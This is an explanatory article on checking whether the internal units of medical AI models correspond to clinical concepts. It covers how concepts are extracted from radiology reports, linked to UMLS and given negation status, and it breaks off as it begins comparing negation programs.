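# Testing whether a medical model's internal concepts match the clinical concepts in physicians' reports

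## What is compared, and what a match would show

To make a prediction, a medical AI model converts a scan, a heart tracing or a patient's record into long lists of numbers. Researchers often describe parts of the model in clinical terms, saying for example that one part represents fluid around the lung and another an enlarged heart. One way to test these descriptions is to compare the parts with physicians' reports on the same patients.

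The developers of a model that reads chest X-rays might notice an internal part that responds strongly to some scans. After looking through a few dozen of those scans, they name the part "pneumothorax", the medical term for air between the lung and the chest wall. The hospital has thousands more scans, each with a radiologist's report. If the name is right, the part should respond strongly to scans whose reports record a pneumothorax and weakly to the others. Checking this mostly requires carefully matching responses to reports. Interpreting the result is harder, because the report may be wrong about whether the patient has a pneumothorax, and the model may base its prediction on something other than the air.

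### Units and how to obtain them

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. A *unit* is any internal part of the model with a measurable response, and its *activation* is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input. The units in published work are mostly single neurons, concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoder features.

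A neuron is one entry in a layer's list. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, trained a network to classify patches of mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. They took the 60 neurons that most often influenced its decisions, out of 2,048 in the last convolutional layer, and showed a radiologist and a medical physicist the patches that activated each one most. At least one of the two experts could name a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60, including calcified blood vessels and masses with smooth edges, although nobody had taught the network those categories. A related study of several mammogram networks, *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), describes some neurons with no connection to breast cancer that the experts could identify, and others that respond to a mix of different things. The usual explanation for these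 mixed responses is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron encodes several. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, give the same explanation for a model of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) instead represents a concept as a direction in the activations of a whole layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. The researcher collects examples that show the concept and examples that do not, runs both groups through the model, records the layer's activations and trains a linear classifier to separate the groups. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary. For a new scan with layer activations $\mathbf{h}$, the dot product $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ measures how far the scan lies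 in the direction of the concept, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the CAV scaled to length one.

The quality of a CAV depends on the examples used to build it. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) used 250 positive and 250 negative chest X-rays per vector. For atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), vectors from two different hospital datasets had an average similarity of only 0.10, on a scale where random vectors score about zero and identical ones score 1. Averaging many vectors within each dataset before comparing them raised the similarity to 0.41. Two vectors with the same clinical name can therefore differ considerably. When labelled images are scarce, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, build the vector from a sentence, using a second model that places images and text in a common space.

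Researchers applied CAVs to medicine early. Kim and colleagues tried them on a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model* (Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, 2023) did the same with a model for seizures and fist movements in electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity).

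A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labelled examples at all. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, who applied one to a model of abdominal CT scans, use a standard form:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d \mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

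$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

- $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of $m$ activations that the model produces for one input at the chosen layer.
- $W_e$ (a table of $k \times m$ weights) and $\mathbf{b}_e$ ($k$ offsets) make up the encoder. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
- $\mathbf{z}$ holds the activations of the $k$ features, and each feature is a unit.
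- $W_d$ (a table of $m \times k$ weights) and $\mathbf{b}_d$ ($m$ offsets) make up the decoder, which turns $\mathbf{z}$ back into $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, an approximation of $\mathbf{h}$. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Its first term is the squared error of the approximation. Its second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by $\lambda$, a constant that the researcher chooses.

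The second term is a penalty that pushes most features to zero on any one input. It reflects the idea, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, that a whole dataset spans many concepts while a single example contains few. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has dimensions. Duan and colleagues, for example, went from 768 dimensions to 8,192 features, with about 128 active for each snippet of ECG.

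On ECGs, this seems to give cleaner units. Duan and colleagues scored each unit by AUROC, the probability that it activates more on a random recording with a diagnosis than on a random one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Over 16 diagnoses, the best SAE feature averaged 0.88, against 0.78 for the best single dimension of the original model. Some of that gap may exist because there were more than ten times as many SAE features to choose from.

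Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are worth using when nobody can specify the concept in advance. They review tests on language models in which simple classifiers, trained on the raw activations, detected known concepts at least as well as SAE features did. By that reasoning, a researcher who only wants to know whether a model represents pneumothorax should probably start with a CAV. An SAE is better suited to finding out what other concepts the model represents, but its features are unnamed, and any name someone gives them is a hypothesis.

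### Why reports serve as the reference

Testing the hypothesis requires knowing which patients have the finding. Paying radiologists to label scans from scratch is slow and expensive, but hospitals produce reports anyway. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) counts 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 studies in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one Boston hospital that pairs images with free-text reports. (A *study* is one examination of one patient, such as a scan or an ECG, with its report.) An expert wrote each report, usually with access to the patient's history and earlier images.

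Reports also aren't limited to a fixed list of answers. The program that supplies the standard labels for MIMIC-CXR covers 14 categories, none of which matches a unit that responds to calcium in the wall of the aorta, though radiologists often write about such findings. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, extracted 376,194 distinct observations from the CT reports of 38,317 patients. Many of those will be rewordings of one another, but even after heavy merging the vocabulary is far richer than any label list, which matters when explaining an SAE's thousands of features.

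Many medical models were trained on reports, so agreement between their units and radiologists' wording is less surprising than it would be in a model trained only on images. For example, Haque and colleagues used reports only to evaluate their SAE. But the model they analyzed, Merlin, had already been trained on CT scans together with text. Agreement is also less surprising for a CAV whose positive and negative examples came from report labels.

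### From report text to match score

For the pneumothorax unit, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Extract the findings, diseases, devices and body parts that radiologists mentioned, and link each phrase to one identifier in a vocabulary such as the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), so that synonyms count as the same *report concept*.
2. Decide whether each mention means that the finding is present, absent or uncertain. "No pneumothorax" contains the word and rules out the condition.
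3. Give every study a *report-derived label* for the concept, for instance 1 for pneumothorax and 0 for none.
4. Run the model on the scans alone, and reduce the unit's activations to one number per study.
5. Compute a *match score*, which is any number that measures how well the activations agree with the labels. AUROC is a common choice.

The score then needs a chance level to stand against, since among thousands of units a few will match almost any label by luck.

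### Three claims that a match might support

Suppose the pneumothorax unit reaches an AUROC of 0.9 on patients whom nobody used to find or name it. People may take that number as support for any of these claims:

- The unit predicts what the physician wrote.
- The unit tracks the finding in the patient.
- The model uses the unit as evidence of that finding.

Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. The score directly tests the claim about the physician's writing. If the score remains clearly better than chance on new patients, that claim is well supported, and the match has practical uses, such as searching an archive for scans that probably have a certain kind of report.

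Drawing conclusions about the patient from the report takes further evidence, because reports and images often disagree. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without access to the reports, and another radiologist labelled the reports without access to the images. Agreement, averaged over eight labels, was an F1 score between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how one counts uncertain wording. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and spurious positives.) In 101 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart that the report reader had marked negative, partly because radiologists in intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, do not consistently mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. In 65 studies, the report reader marked fluid around the lung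 as present and the image readers did not, often because the radiologist who wrote the report had earlier films and described the fluid as shrinking.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the comparison was done. The report reader saw only the summary section of each report and was told to leave a broad category blank when a narrower one applied. Full reports would probably agree with the images somewhat better. But *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes similar disagreement in 1,000 chest X-ray studies. 239 reports counted as normal although the images were annotated as abnormal, and 194 counted as abnormal although image review found nothing wrong.

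These errors can lower a good unit's score. A unit that responded perfectly to air in the chest would lose points wherever the radiologist did not mention the air. Haque and colleagues say of their own scores that a mismatch shows only that the report lacks support for a concept, not that the concept is wrong. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features of abdominal CT scans that are associated with a higher risk of later disease, and radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of those they found. Such features might correspond to real signs that radiologists see no reason to write down, or to something of no clinical interest, and the reports cannot show which.

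A unit can also score well by responding to something other than the finding. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on the X-ray. A unit that responds to the tube will activate strongly for many patients whose reports mention pneumothorax, but it will miss untreated patients, for whom detection matters most. The drain is a *confounder*, something that occurs with the finding and could be what the unit responds to instead. Rafferty and Rajan note that drains and breathing tubes are common in MIMIC-CXR, so this is a practical concern.

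A separate question is whether the model uses the unit, since a network can carry information that has little or no effect on its output. Mincu and colleagues warned in their work on kidney injury that the presence of a concept does not guarantee that the model relies on it. The best numbers on this come from EEG. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) covers three models, five clinical tasks and 63 standard signal features, such as the power in a frequency band, for a total of 945 combinations. In 847 of them, a linear probe could read the feature from the model's activations. The researchers then erased the part of the activations that varied with the feature, let the rest of the network run as usual and measured how much worse it did at its task. In 648 of these combinations, performance dropped reliably, and by more than after erasing a random part of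 the same activations. In the other 199, nearly a quarter of the readable cases, the test did not confirm that the model used the information.

Signal features are simpler than clinical findings, and the test may have missed a small effect, so the share could be quite different for a pneumothorax unit. The gap is still hard to dismiss, and no comparison with reports can close it, because the comparison does not involve the model's output.

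An erasure experiment would not be enough by itself to show a match. Suppose that someone switches off the supposed pneumothorax unit and the model's predicted probability of pneumothorax falls. This shows that the model depends on the unit, but the result would be the same if the unit detected chest drains and the model used them to predict pneumothorax.

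## Finding clinical concepts in reports and linking them to a vocabulary

Radiologists may write "pneumothorax" or "PTX", and a program that searches only for the first term misses the second. The extraction program therefore has to find both terms and give them the same code. Assigning the code is called *entity linking*.

The codes usually come from UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies that the US National Library of Medicine first released in 1990. According to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026), the second release of 2025 contained 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names for them, drawn from 190 source vocabularies. Each concept has a concept unique identifier (CUI). For example, C0024117 stands for chronic obstructive airway disease, whichever of its names a physician uses. UMLS also sorts concepts into about 130 *semantic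 types*, broad categories such as "Disease or Syndrome" and "Pharmacologic Substance". Many researchers link to only one of the source vocabularies, SNOMED CT, which hospitals use in electronic records.

### One report, step by step

Here is a short invented report on a chest X-ray.

> INDICATION: Shortness of breath, evaluate for pneumonia.
>
> HISTORY: COPD.
>
> FINDINGS: Right central line ends in the RA. Left chest tube in place. Small left apical pneumothorax. Opacity in the left lower lobe. No pleural effusion.
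>
> IMPRESSION: Small left PTX. LLL opacity.

The program should read only the findings and the impression, which record what the radiologist concluded from the scan. The indication gives the reason for the X-ray, and the history lists what doctors already knew. A program that read everything could mark this study positive for pneumonia, which nobody has found, and for COPD, which may not be visible in the image. The extraction software in *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) avoids this by putting clinical indications in a separate category.

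*Jolia* (Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) extracted concepts from the findings alone, which misses anything that appears only in the impression. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for grading radiology reports, has extraction rules that explicitly include the impression but leave out recommendations for the patient's care and remarks about the quality of the examination, such as "Thyroid not characterized". A drawback of including the impression is that radiologists may draw on the patient's history when they name a diagnosis there. If the program records which section each phrase came from, researchers can later repeat the comparison on the findings alone.

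Next, the program splits the text into sentences, so that the "no" before "pleural effusion" doesn't also negate the pneumothorax. Simple splitters can end a sentence in the wrong place when they reach a numbered list or a decimal point ("1.5 cm"). In *Ontology-Based Concept Distillation for Radiology Report Retrieval and Labeling*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) built a pipeline that links chest X-ray reports to UMLS. They gave their extraction model both the whole report and the separate sentences, because the combination was more accurate than either alone.

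That model, RadGraph-XL, finds the phrases and labels each as anatomy ("left lower lobe") or an observation ("opacity"). This step works fairly well on radiology reports. Language models in *RadAnnotate* (2026) reached an F1 of 0.87, although each was tested only on sentences that contained the type of phrase it had to find.

The program then lists candidate CUIs for each phrase. Nützel and colleagues used SapBERT, a language model trained to give synonyms similar lists of numbers. They ran it on the phrase from the report and on every SNOMED CT name in UMLS, then kept the 128 names whose numbers were closest to the phrase's. They left out the other vocabularies because mixing them led to conflicting CUIs.

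They first filtered the candidates by semantic type, allowing four types for observations and five for anatomies, and then took the closest name that remained. In the invented report, if the program has marked "RA" as an anatomy, the filter removes rheumatoid arthritis but keeps both the right atrium (a chamber of the heart) and the renal artery. Choosing between those two requires the rest of the sentence, which shows that the line ends in the heart.

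Finally, the program merges near-synonyms and subtypes into the report concepts that researchers will compare with units. The output might look like this, with names in place of codes:

| Phrase | Section | Linked concept | Kind | Report concept after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| central line | Findings | Central venous catheter | Device | Central venous catheter |
| RA | Findings | Right atrium | Body part | None (location of the catheter) |
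| chest tube | Findings | Chest tube | Device | Chest drain |
| left apical pneumothorax | Findings | Apical pneumothorax | Finding | Pneumothorax |
| opacity, left lower lobe | Findings | Lung opacity, located in the left lower lobe | Finding | Lung opacity |
| pleural effusion | Findings | Pleural effusion | Finding | Pleural effusion (ruled out) |
| PTX | Impression | Pneumothorax | Finding | Pneumothorax |
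| LLL opacity | Impression | Lung opacity, located in the left lower lobe | Finding | Lung opacity |

Researchers can also start from the vocabulary. Haque and colleagues, working on abdominal CT, queried UMLS with radiology terms to get a list of relevant concepts, then asked ChatGPT for more synonyms. A fixed list is easier to check, but it omits any finding that nobody thought to include.

### How different programs choose a concept

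Dictionary matching is the oldest approach. MetaMap, a program that also comes from the National Library of Medicine, searches the text for UMLS names and their grammatical variants and ranks the possible matches. QuickUMLS also accepts text that is spelled similarly to a UMLS name. One way to measure similarity is to cut both words into overlapping three-letter pieces and divide the number of shared pieces by the number of distinct pieces. "Pneumothorax" and "pneumothoraces" share 9 of 13 pieces, which gives 0.69. The default threshold in QuickUMLS is 0.7, so by this measure the plural would not match unless the dictionary listed it separately.

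ScispaCy, a software library for biomedical text, uses a trained neural network to identify candidate phrases and a separate linker to find UMLS names with similar spelling. The linker doesn't use the rest of the sentence, so it has little information for choosing between the meanings of an ambiguous abbreviation.

MedCAT does use the surrounding words. As Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*, describe it, the program finds possible names with a dictionary and a spell checker. If a name is ambiguous, it computes

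$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{2s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left(\mathbf{w}_{-i}+\mathbf{w}_{+i}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(k) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{c}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_k\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{c}\rVert}\right)$$

- $\mathbf{w}_{-i}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{+i}$ are lists of numbers that represent the $i$-th word before and after the name.
- $s$ is the number of words used on each side, typically 9 for a long context and 2 for a short one.
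- $\mathbf{c}$ is the average over those words, and $\mathbf{v}_k$ represents the typical context of candidate concept $k$.

MedCAT accepts a candidate concept if the text around the mention is similar enough to the concept's typical context to pass a threshold. It learns these typical contexts from names that have only one meaning, without any hand-labelled text. For example, "Chronic Obstructive Airway Disease" can only refer to C0024117, so the words around it are a safe example of that concept's context. About 95% of UMLS concepts have at least one such name.

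The simplest way to link a concept with a large language model (LLM) is to ask for its code, which the model has to produce from memory. A safer method is to retrieve a few candidates first and have the model pick one. *UMCR* (Lamarche and Zouag, 2026) lets the model search UMLS for itself. The model can look up a concept's definition, move to broader, narrower or neighbouring concepts, and then choose one or decide that none fits. It took an average of 5.3 such steps per phrase. On four datasets, searching this way raised F1 by about 7 points over a fixed routine of retrieving candidates and picking one.

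MCM, a system described in Columbia University's *Beyond the Guesswork*, uses the language model only to clarify the phrase. The model uses context to expand an abbreviation, the system checks that the meaning hasn't changed, and ordinary matching then assigns the CUI.

### How accurate the links are

In 2020, Kraljevic and colleagues compared several of these programs on two collections of text that people had linked to UMLS by hand. A link counted only if both the phrase and the concept were exactly right. On MedMentions, a set of 4,392 abstracts of biomedical papers, F1 was 0.37 for MetaMap, 0.43 for scispaCy and 0.45 for MedCAT. On clinical notes from ShARe/CLEF, another public collection, F1 was 0.63 for MetaMap, 0.56 for scispaCy and 0.74 for MedCAT.

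Results from 2026 are not obviously better. Lamarche and Zouag counted a link as correct if its phrase overlapped with the annotated one and its code was identical. UMCR is their own system. All three LLM-based systems ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

| System | Method | ShARe/CLEF (discharge notes) | MIMIC-IV (intensive care notes) | MedMentions (abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMCR | LLM searches the vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
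| AutoPCR | LLM picks from retrieved candidates | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| REAL | LLM picks from retrieved candidates | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| QuickUMLS | Dictionary | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| NCBO Annotator | Dictionary | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, because the two tests used different parts of the data, different target vocabularies and different rules for a correct link. But they suggest that linking free text to a huge vocabulary is still far from solved.

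Larger models still have this problem when they have to recall codes from memory. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave three models the exact phrases to link in hospital discharge summaries. GPT-5.2 chose the right SNOMED CT code 30% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45% of the time. Between 14% and 19% of the models' codes did not exist in the current US release. Retrieving five candidate codes first almost eliminated the invented codes, but the models still did much worse than KIRI, a dictionary-based system. On a measure of overlap with the annotators' linked text, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the models scored at most 0.15 and KIRI scored 0.50.

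The comparison is somewhat unfair because KIRI had learned from annotated summaries in the same collection and the language models had not. The researchers also work for a company that sells a linker, and they had used its software to extend the annotations. Newer models may well do better. Looking up each code in the current release catches invented codes, but not a real code for the wrong concept.

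Accuracy is much higher when the list of concepts is short. Khlaut and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the findings in CT reports into 252 categories, and a radiologist checked 100 examinations for errors. For chest CT, 96.5% of the extracted findings were correct, and the model found 93.8% of the findings in the reports. For abdominal CT, the figures were 97.5% and 95.1%. Local training also helps. An untrained MedCAT had an F1 of 0.64 on 14 groups of common conditions at a London hospital. Training on the hospital's records raised it to 0.89, and corrections from clinicians raised it to 0.95.

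Linking to UMLS may not help with the most common findings. Nützel and colleagues trained the same image classifier on 706 chest X-rays with different sets of labels and tested it on images that radiologists had checked. The average AUROC was 0.805 with the standard MIMIC-CXR labels, 0.782 with labels from the UMLS pipeline alone, and 0.802 with a combination of the two. The argument for linking therefore depends on the findings that the standard labels leave out.

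A program that finds more concepts may link a smaller share of them correctly. Zeng and colleagues, who reviewed how researchers use UMLS in medical question answering, ran MetaMap and scispaCy on 1,272 exam questions. MetaMap returned more entities for every question text, with an average of 114 against 58. The researchers then checked by hand the links that both programs made for 40 answer options. They found that 36% of MetaMap's links were correct, compared with 47% of scispaCy's. The rest were wrong or too generic to be useful. However, MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, while scispaCy did so for 36. A program that returns more concepts may therefore suit a project that filters heavily afterwards.

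The version of UMLS matters as well. When Zeng and colleagues kept scispaCy's phrases fixed and moved from the first release of 2020 to the first release of 2021, the average number of linked concepts per question rose from 58 to 72. Yet 84% of the 25 publications they reviewed did not name the release. Their reporting checklist begins with these items:

- the UMLS release
- the source vocabularies, and any filters on concepts and relations
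- the extra information attached to each concept, such as definitions and semantic types
- the linker and any settings changed from the default
- how much of the text the linker covered, and which items it left unlinked

The rest of the checklist is about retrieving related concepts for a language model to read, which a comparison with reports doesn't involve.

### Errors that distort the comparison

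Random linking errors mostly add noise, which pulls a good unit's score towards chance. Systematic errors can do more harm by matching the unit to the wrong concept.

Abbreviations are an obvious source of linking errors. If the linker always links "RA" to rheumatoid arthritis, every report that describes a catheter ending in the "RA", meaning the right atrium, will count as positive for arthritis, and a unit that responds to catheters will appear to detect arthritis. The MCM system handles abbreviations better than an earlier system, KrissBERT, but is still unreliable. For abbreviated phrases in MedMentions that were not in its training data, its first choice was correct 36.3% of the time, compared with 11.5% for KrissBERT.

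In *Fast, Structured Clinical Documentation via Contextual Autocomplete* (2020), Gopinath, Agrawal and colleagues used a cruder rule for ambiguous abbreviations in emergency department notes. "MS", for example, can mean mitral stenosis or multiple sclerosis. If an abbreviation almost always had one meaning in that department, they used that meaning, and otherwise they ignored the abbreviation. This misses some true mentions, but that is usually better than adding false ones. The rule has to fit the reports, since a cardiology department will use "MS" differently from a neurology clinic.

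A link can also be roughly right but at the wrong level of detail. Born and colleagues found that Amazon's commercial linker often chose a concept such as "Adverse reaction" where the annotators had "Adverse reaction to drug". Its F1 was 0.0025 when its first choice had to be exact and 0.22 when any of its first five choices was accepted. Most accuracy figures count such a near miss the same as a link to an unrelated disease. *MedPath* (Mishra, Aziz and Calixto, 2025) extended nine linking datasets with the full path from general to specific concepts, so researchers can measure how far off a link is.

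Splitting a phrase causes a different problem. If the program links "left lower lobe" and "opacity" separately, it marks the study as positive for opacity in general and for a part of the lung that nearly every patient has. A unit that responds to opacities only in that lobe then has no matching report concept. To avoid this, Nützel and colleagues searched for each phrase twice, once by itself and once joined to the phrases that modify it. Leaving two findings together is the opposite mistake. For example, the rules in *RadMatch* split "Spondylosis with L1 height loss" because a worn spine and a collapsed vertebra are separate findings.

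Anatomical terms cause problems even when they are linked correctly. An extractor that removes only the negated finding from "No consolidations in the lung" will keep "lung". Nearly every chest X-ray report mentions the lungs, so almost no studies can serve as negatives, and those that can may just have unusually short reports. Nützel and colleagues therefore extended the negation to the body part and counted it as present only if the report also described a positive observation there. When matching units to concepts, it is probably simplest to use body parts only as the locations of findings.

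### Choosing the level of detail

Even if every term in the reports is linked to the right vocabulary concept, someone has to decide which concepts count as the same. For example, a set of 1,000 chest X-ray studies might include 50 with a pneumothorax. The radiologists wrote "apical pneumothorax" in 18 of those reports, named another subtype in 8, and wrote only "pneumothorax" in 24. Another 180 studies have a different abnormality of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. An ideal pneumothorax unit would activate more strongly for every study with a pneumothorax than for any study without one, and its activations would otherwise be random.

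| What counts as positive | Positive studies | AUROC of the ideal unit |
|---|---|---|
| Apical pneumothorax only | 18 | 0.98 |
| "Pneumothorax" with no subtype | 24 | 0.99 |
| Pneumothorax and all its subtypes | 50 | 1.00 |
| Any abnormality of the pleura | 230 | 0.61 |

The number of positive studies varies more than tenfold across levels, although the reports and the unit stay the same. At the broadest level, a perfect detector looks only a little better than chance. At the narrow levels, its AUROC is still excellent, but with the "no subtype" label, 26 of the 50 studies that activate the unit most strongly count as false alarms, although all 26 patients have a pneumothorax.

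No automatic method finds the right level of detail. Nützel and colleagues note that one step up the UMLS hierarchy may be a small change for one disease and a huge one for another. Gopinath and colleagues merged concepts by hand, first combining 8,451 CUIs into 940 entries. They treated concepts as equivalent if the difference had no clinical importance in an emergency department, as with hyperlipidemia and increased LDL (both refer to high levels of fats in the blood). They then sorted the entries into 227 coarser groups, which put "depression", "severe depression" and "chronic depression" together.

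Examples are also scarcer at finer levels of detail. *Prototype-Based Knowledge Guidance for Fine-Grained Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) describes a search of MIMIC-CXR reports for labels at three levels of detail. The labels it found covered 100% of the coarsest level, 96% of the middle level and 82% of the finest.

A sensible default is to label each study with the most specific concept its report supports and every broader concept above it. Researchers can then compare a unit with concepts at several levels. They should list these levels before looking at any activations, because otherwise they could keep changing the definition until some unit fits.

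### Checking a sample by hand

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to accuracy on a new hospital's reports, so researchers need to measure it on their own. A random sample of reports is a good start, but it will contain too few rare findings to estimate accuracy on them well. If 2% of reports mention a pneumothorax, a sample of 200 will include about four that do.

Two further samples are therefore useful for each important concept. The first consists of reports that the program linked to the concept, and shows how many of the links are correct. If 90 out of 100 are correct, the true share is probably between about 84% and 96%. The second consists of reports that the program did not link to the concept. Reading some that contain a loose match, such as "pneumoth" or "PTX", is an efficient way to find missed cases, but wordings that nobody thought to search for can only turn up in the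 random sample.

Two people should mark the reports independently, without seeing the program's output, and a third should settle their disagreements. Besides "correct" and "wrong", the category "too generic" that Zeng and colleagues used is worth keeping, since merging may repair those links. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

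In *Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms* (Oommen, Howlett-Prieto and colleagues, 2023), three trained annotators marked the signs and symptoms in 15 neurology notes. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.85 between two people and 0.76 between a person and a neural network. The annotators discussed their disagreements after each round, but this did not clearly improve agreement, so the researchers suspect that agreement has a ceiling of about 0.9.

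Choosing a code for a phrase is harder than finding the phrase. Oommen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which coders from three professional companies chose exactly the same SNOMED CT code only about half the time. In another study, of eye clinic notes, agreement ranged from 33% to 64%. For lesions in radiology reports, *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* gives an F1 of 0.76 between annotators. If two radiologists agree on only three quarters of the findings, and a program agrees with one of them just as often, their annotations may not be reliable enough to measure much further improvement in the program.

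Checking links with a language model is cheaper but risky. Born and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 review the links their software had added, and it rejected 13% of them. Some of the rejected links were wrong, such as "he admitted" linked to a hospital admission. But the model also rejected correct links in negated phrases such as "no vomiting", apparently because the patient did not have the symptom. Radiology reports are full of negated findings, so this error could remove many of the studies that should count as clear negatives.

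## Deciding whether a finding is present, ruled out, uncertain or unmentioned

A program can correctly link the phrase "no pleural effusion" to the concept of pleural effusion, even though the patient doesn't have one. Before turning links into labels, it has to work out the *assertion status* of each mention, meaning whether the radiologist considers the finding present, absent or uncertain, and whether the finding concerns this patient now. Recognising findings the radiologist has ruled out is called *negation detection*.

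Mistakes at this step have reached public datasets. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The automatic labeller marked the study as positive for pneumonia.

Denials are very common because radiologists list what they looked for and did not find. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, ran a program that detects negation on 42,160 reports of ten kinds from Pittsburgh. The program marked pneumothorax as absent in 98% of its mentions, pleural effusion in 76% and "nodule" in only 14%.

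### What missed denials do to a match score

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-ray reports, radiologists affirm a pleural effusion in 60, rule one out in 400, and do not mention it in 540. If we assume for now that the 540 patients have no effusion, a perfect unit would be active only for the 60 patients who have one.

A program without negation detection counts every mention as a positive. That gives 460 positives, of which 13% are true. F1 is twice the number of studies that are both active and labelled positive, divided by the number of active studies plus the number of positive labels:

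$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 60}{60 + 460} = 0.23$$

Now suppose the program catches 95% of the denials. Only 20 slip through, so there are 80 positives, 75% of them true, and the same unit scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 60}{60 + 80} = 0.86$$

Counting every detected finding as present can make most of the positive labels wrong. In *NegBio*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017) did this with MetaMap on chest X-ray reports from OpenI, a public collection. Precision was 13.8% and F1 was 0.24. On 900 reports from another hospital, precision was 72%, also without negation detection, so the loss of precision depends heavily on the reports and the findings. Most of the difference came from pneumothorax and consolidation, for which MetaMap had very low precision on OpenI.

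### NegEx, ConText and NegBio

The best-known negation program, NegEx, is little more than a list of phrases and a rule about distance. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, describe a procedure that works on one sentence at a time:

1. Replace each finding with its UMLS code, so that "pleural effusion" counts as one word.
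2. Look for a *trigger*, a phrase that usually signals absence, such as "no", "denies" or "no evidence of".
3. Ignore the trigger if it belongs to a longer phrase that only looks like a denial, such as "not ruled out". These are *pseudo-triggers*.
4. Mark a finding as absent if it falls within the trigger's *scope*, which extends over the next five words. A few triggers, such as "unlikely", work backwards from the end of a phrase.

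Later versions also stop the scope early at a *termination term* such as "but".

On 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, NegEx found 78% of the findings that physicians judged absent, and it was right about 84% of the findings it marked as absent. Three triggers ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the findings it correctly marked as absent. Many of the errors came from its five-word scope, which is too short for a long list of findings but long enough for the program to misread "This is not the source of the infection" as a denial of infection.

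*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) keeps NegEx's phrase lists and extends each phrase's scope to the end of the sentence unless a termination term stops it. Unlike NegEx, it also identifies when a finding applies and whose it is. It assumes that every finding is present, recent and the patient's own unless a trigger changes one of these values. "History" makes a finding historical, "father" assigns it to someone else, and "if" or "return" makes it hypothetical, as in "Patient should return if she develops fever".

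In 90 emergency department reports, ConText had a precision and recall of 97% for negation. It was weaker on history, finding 67% of the conditions that a physician had marked as historical, partly because "history" can refer to years or to a few days. Only eight conditions belonged to someone other than the patient, and ConText identified four of them. Imaging findings rarely mention relatives, so for these reports the rules about time are probably more useful than the rules about who has the condition.

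NegBio uses grammar instead of word distance to decide whether a finding is absent. A parser identifies how the words in a sentence depend on each other. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", both findings depend on "clear" through the word "of", and NegBio has a rule that marks any finding in that position as absent, however many words separate it from "clear".

Working through the published rules by hand shows where the three programs differ. The NegEx column uses the 2001 version.

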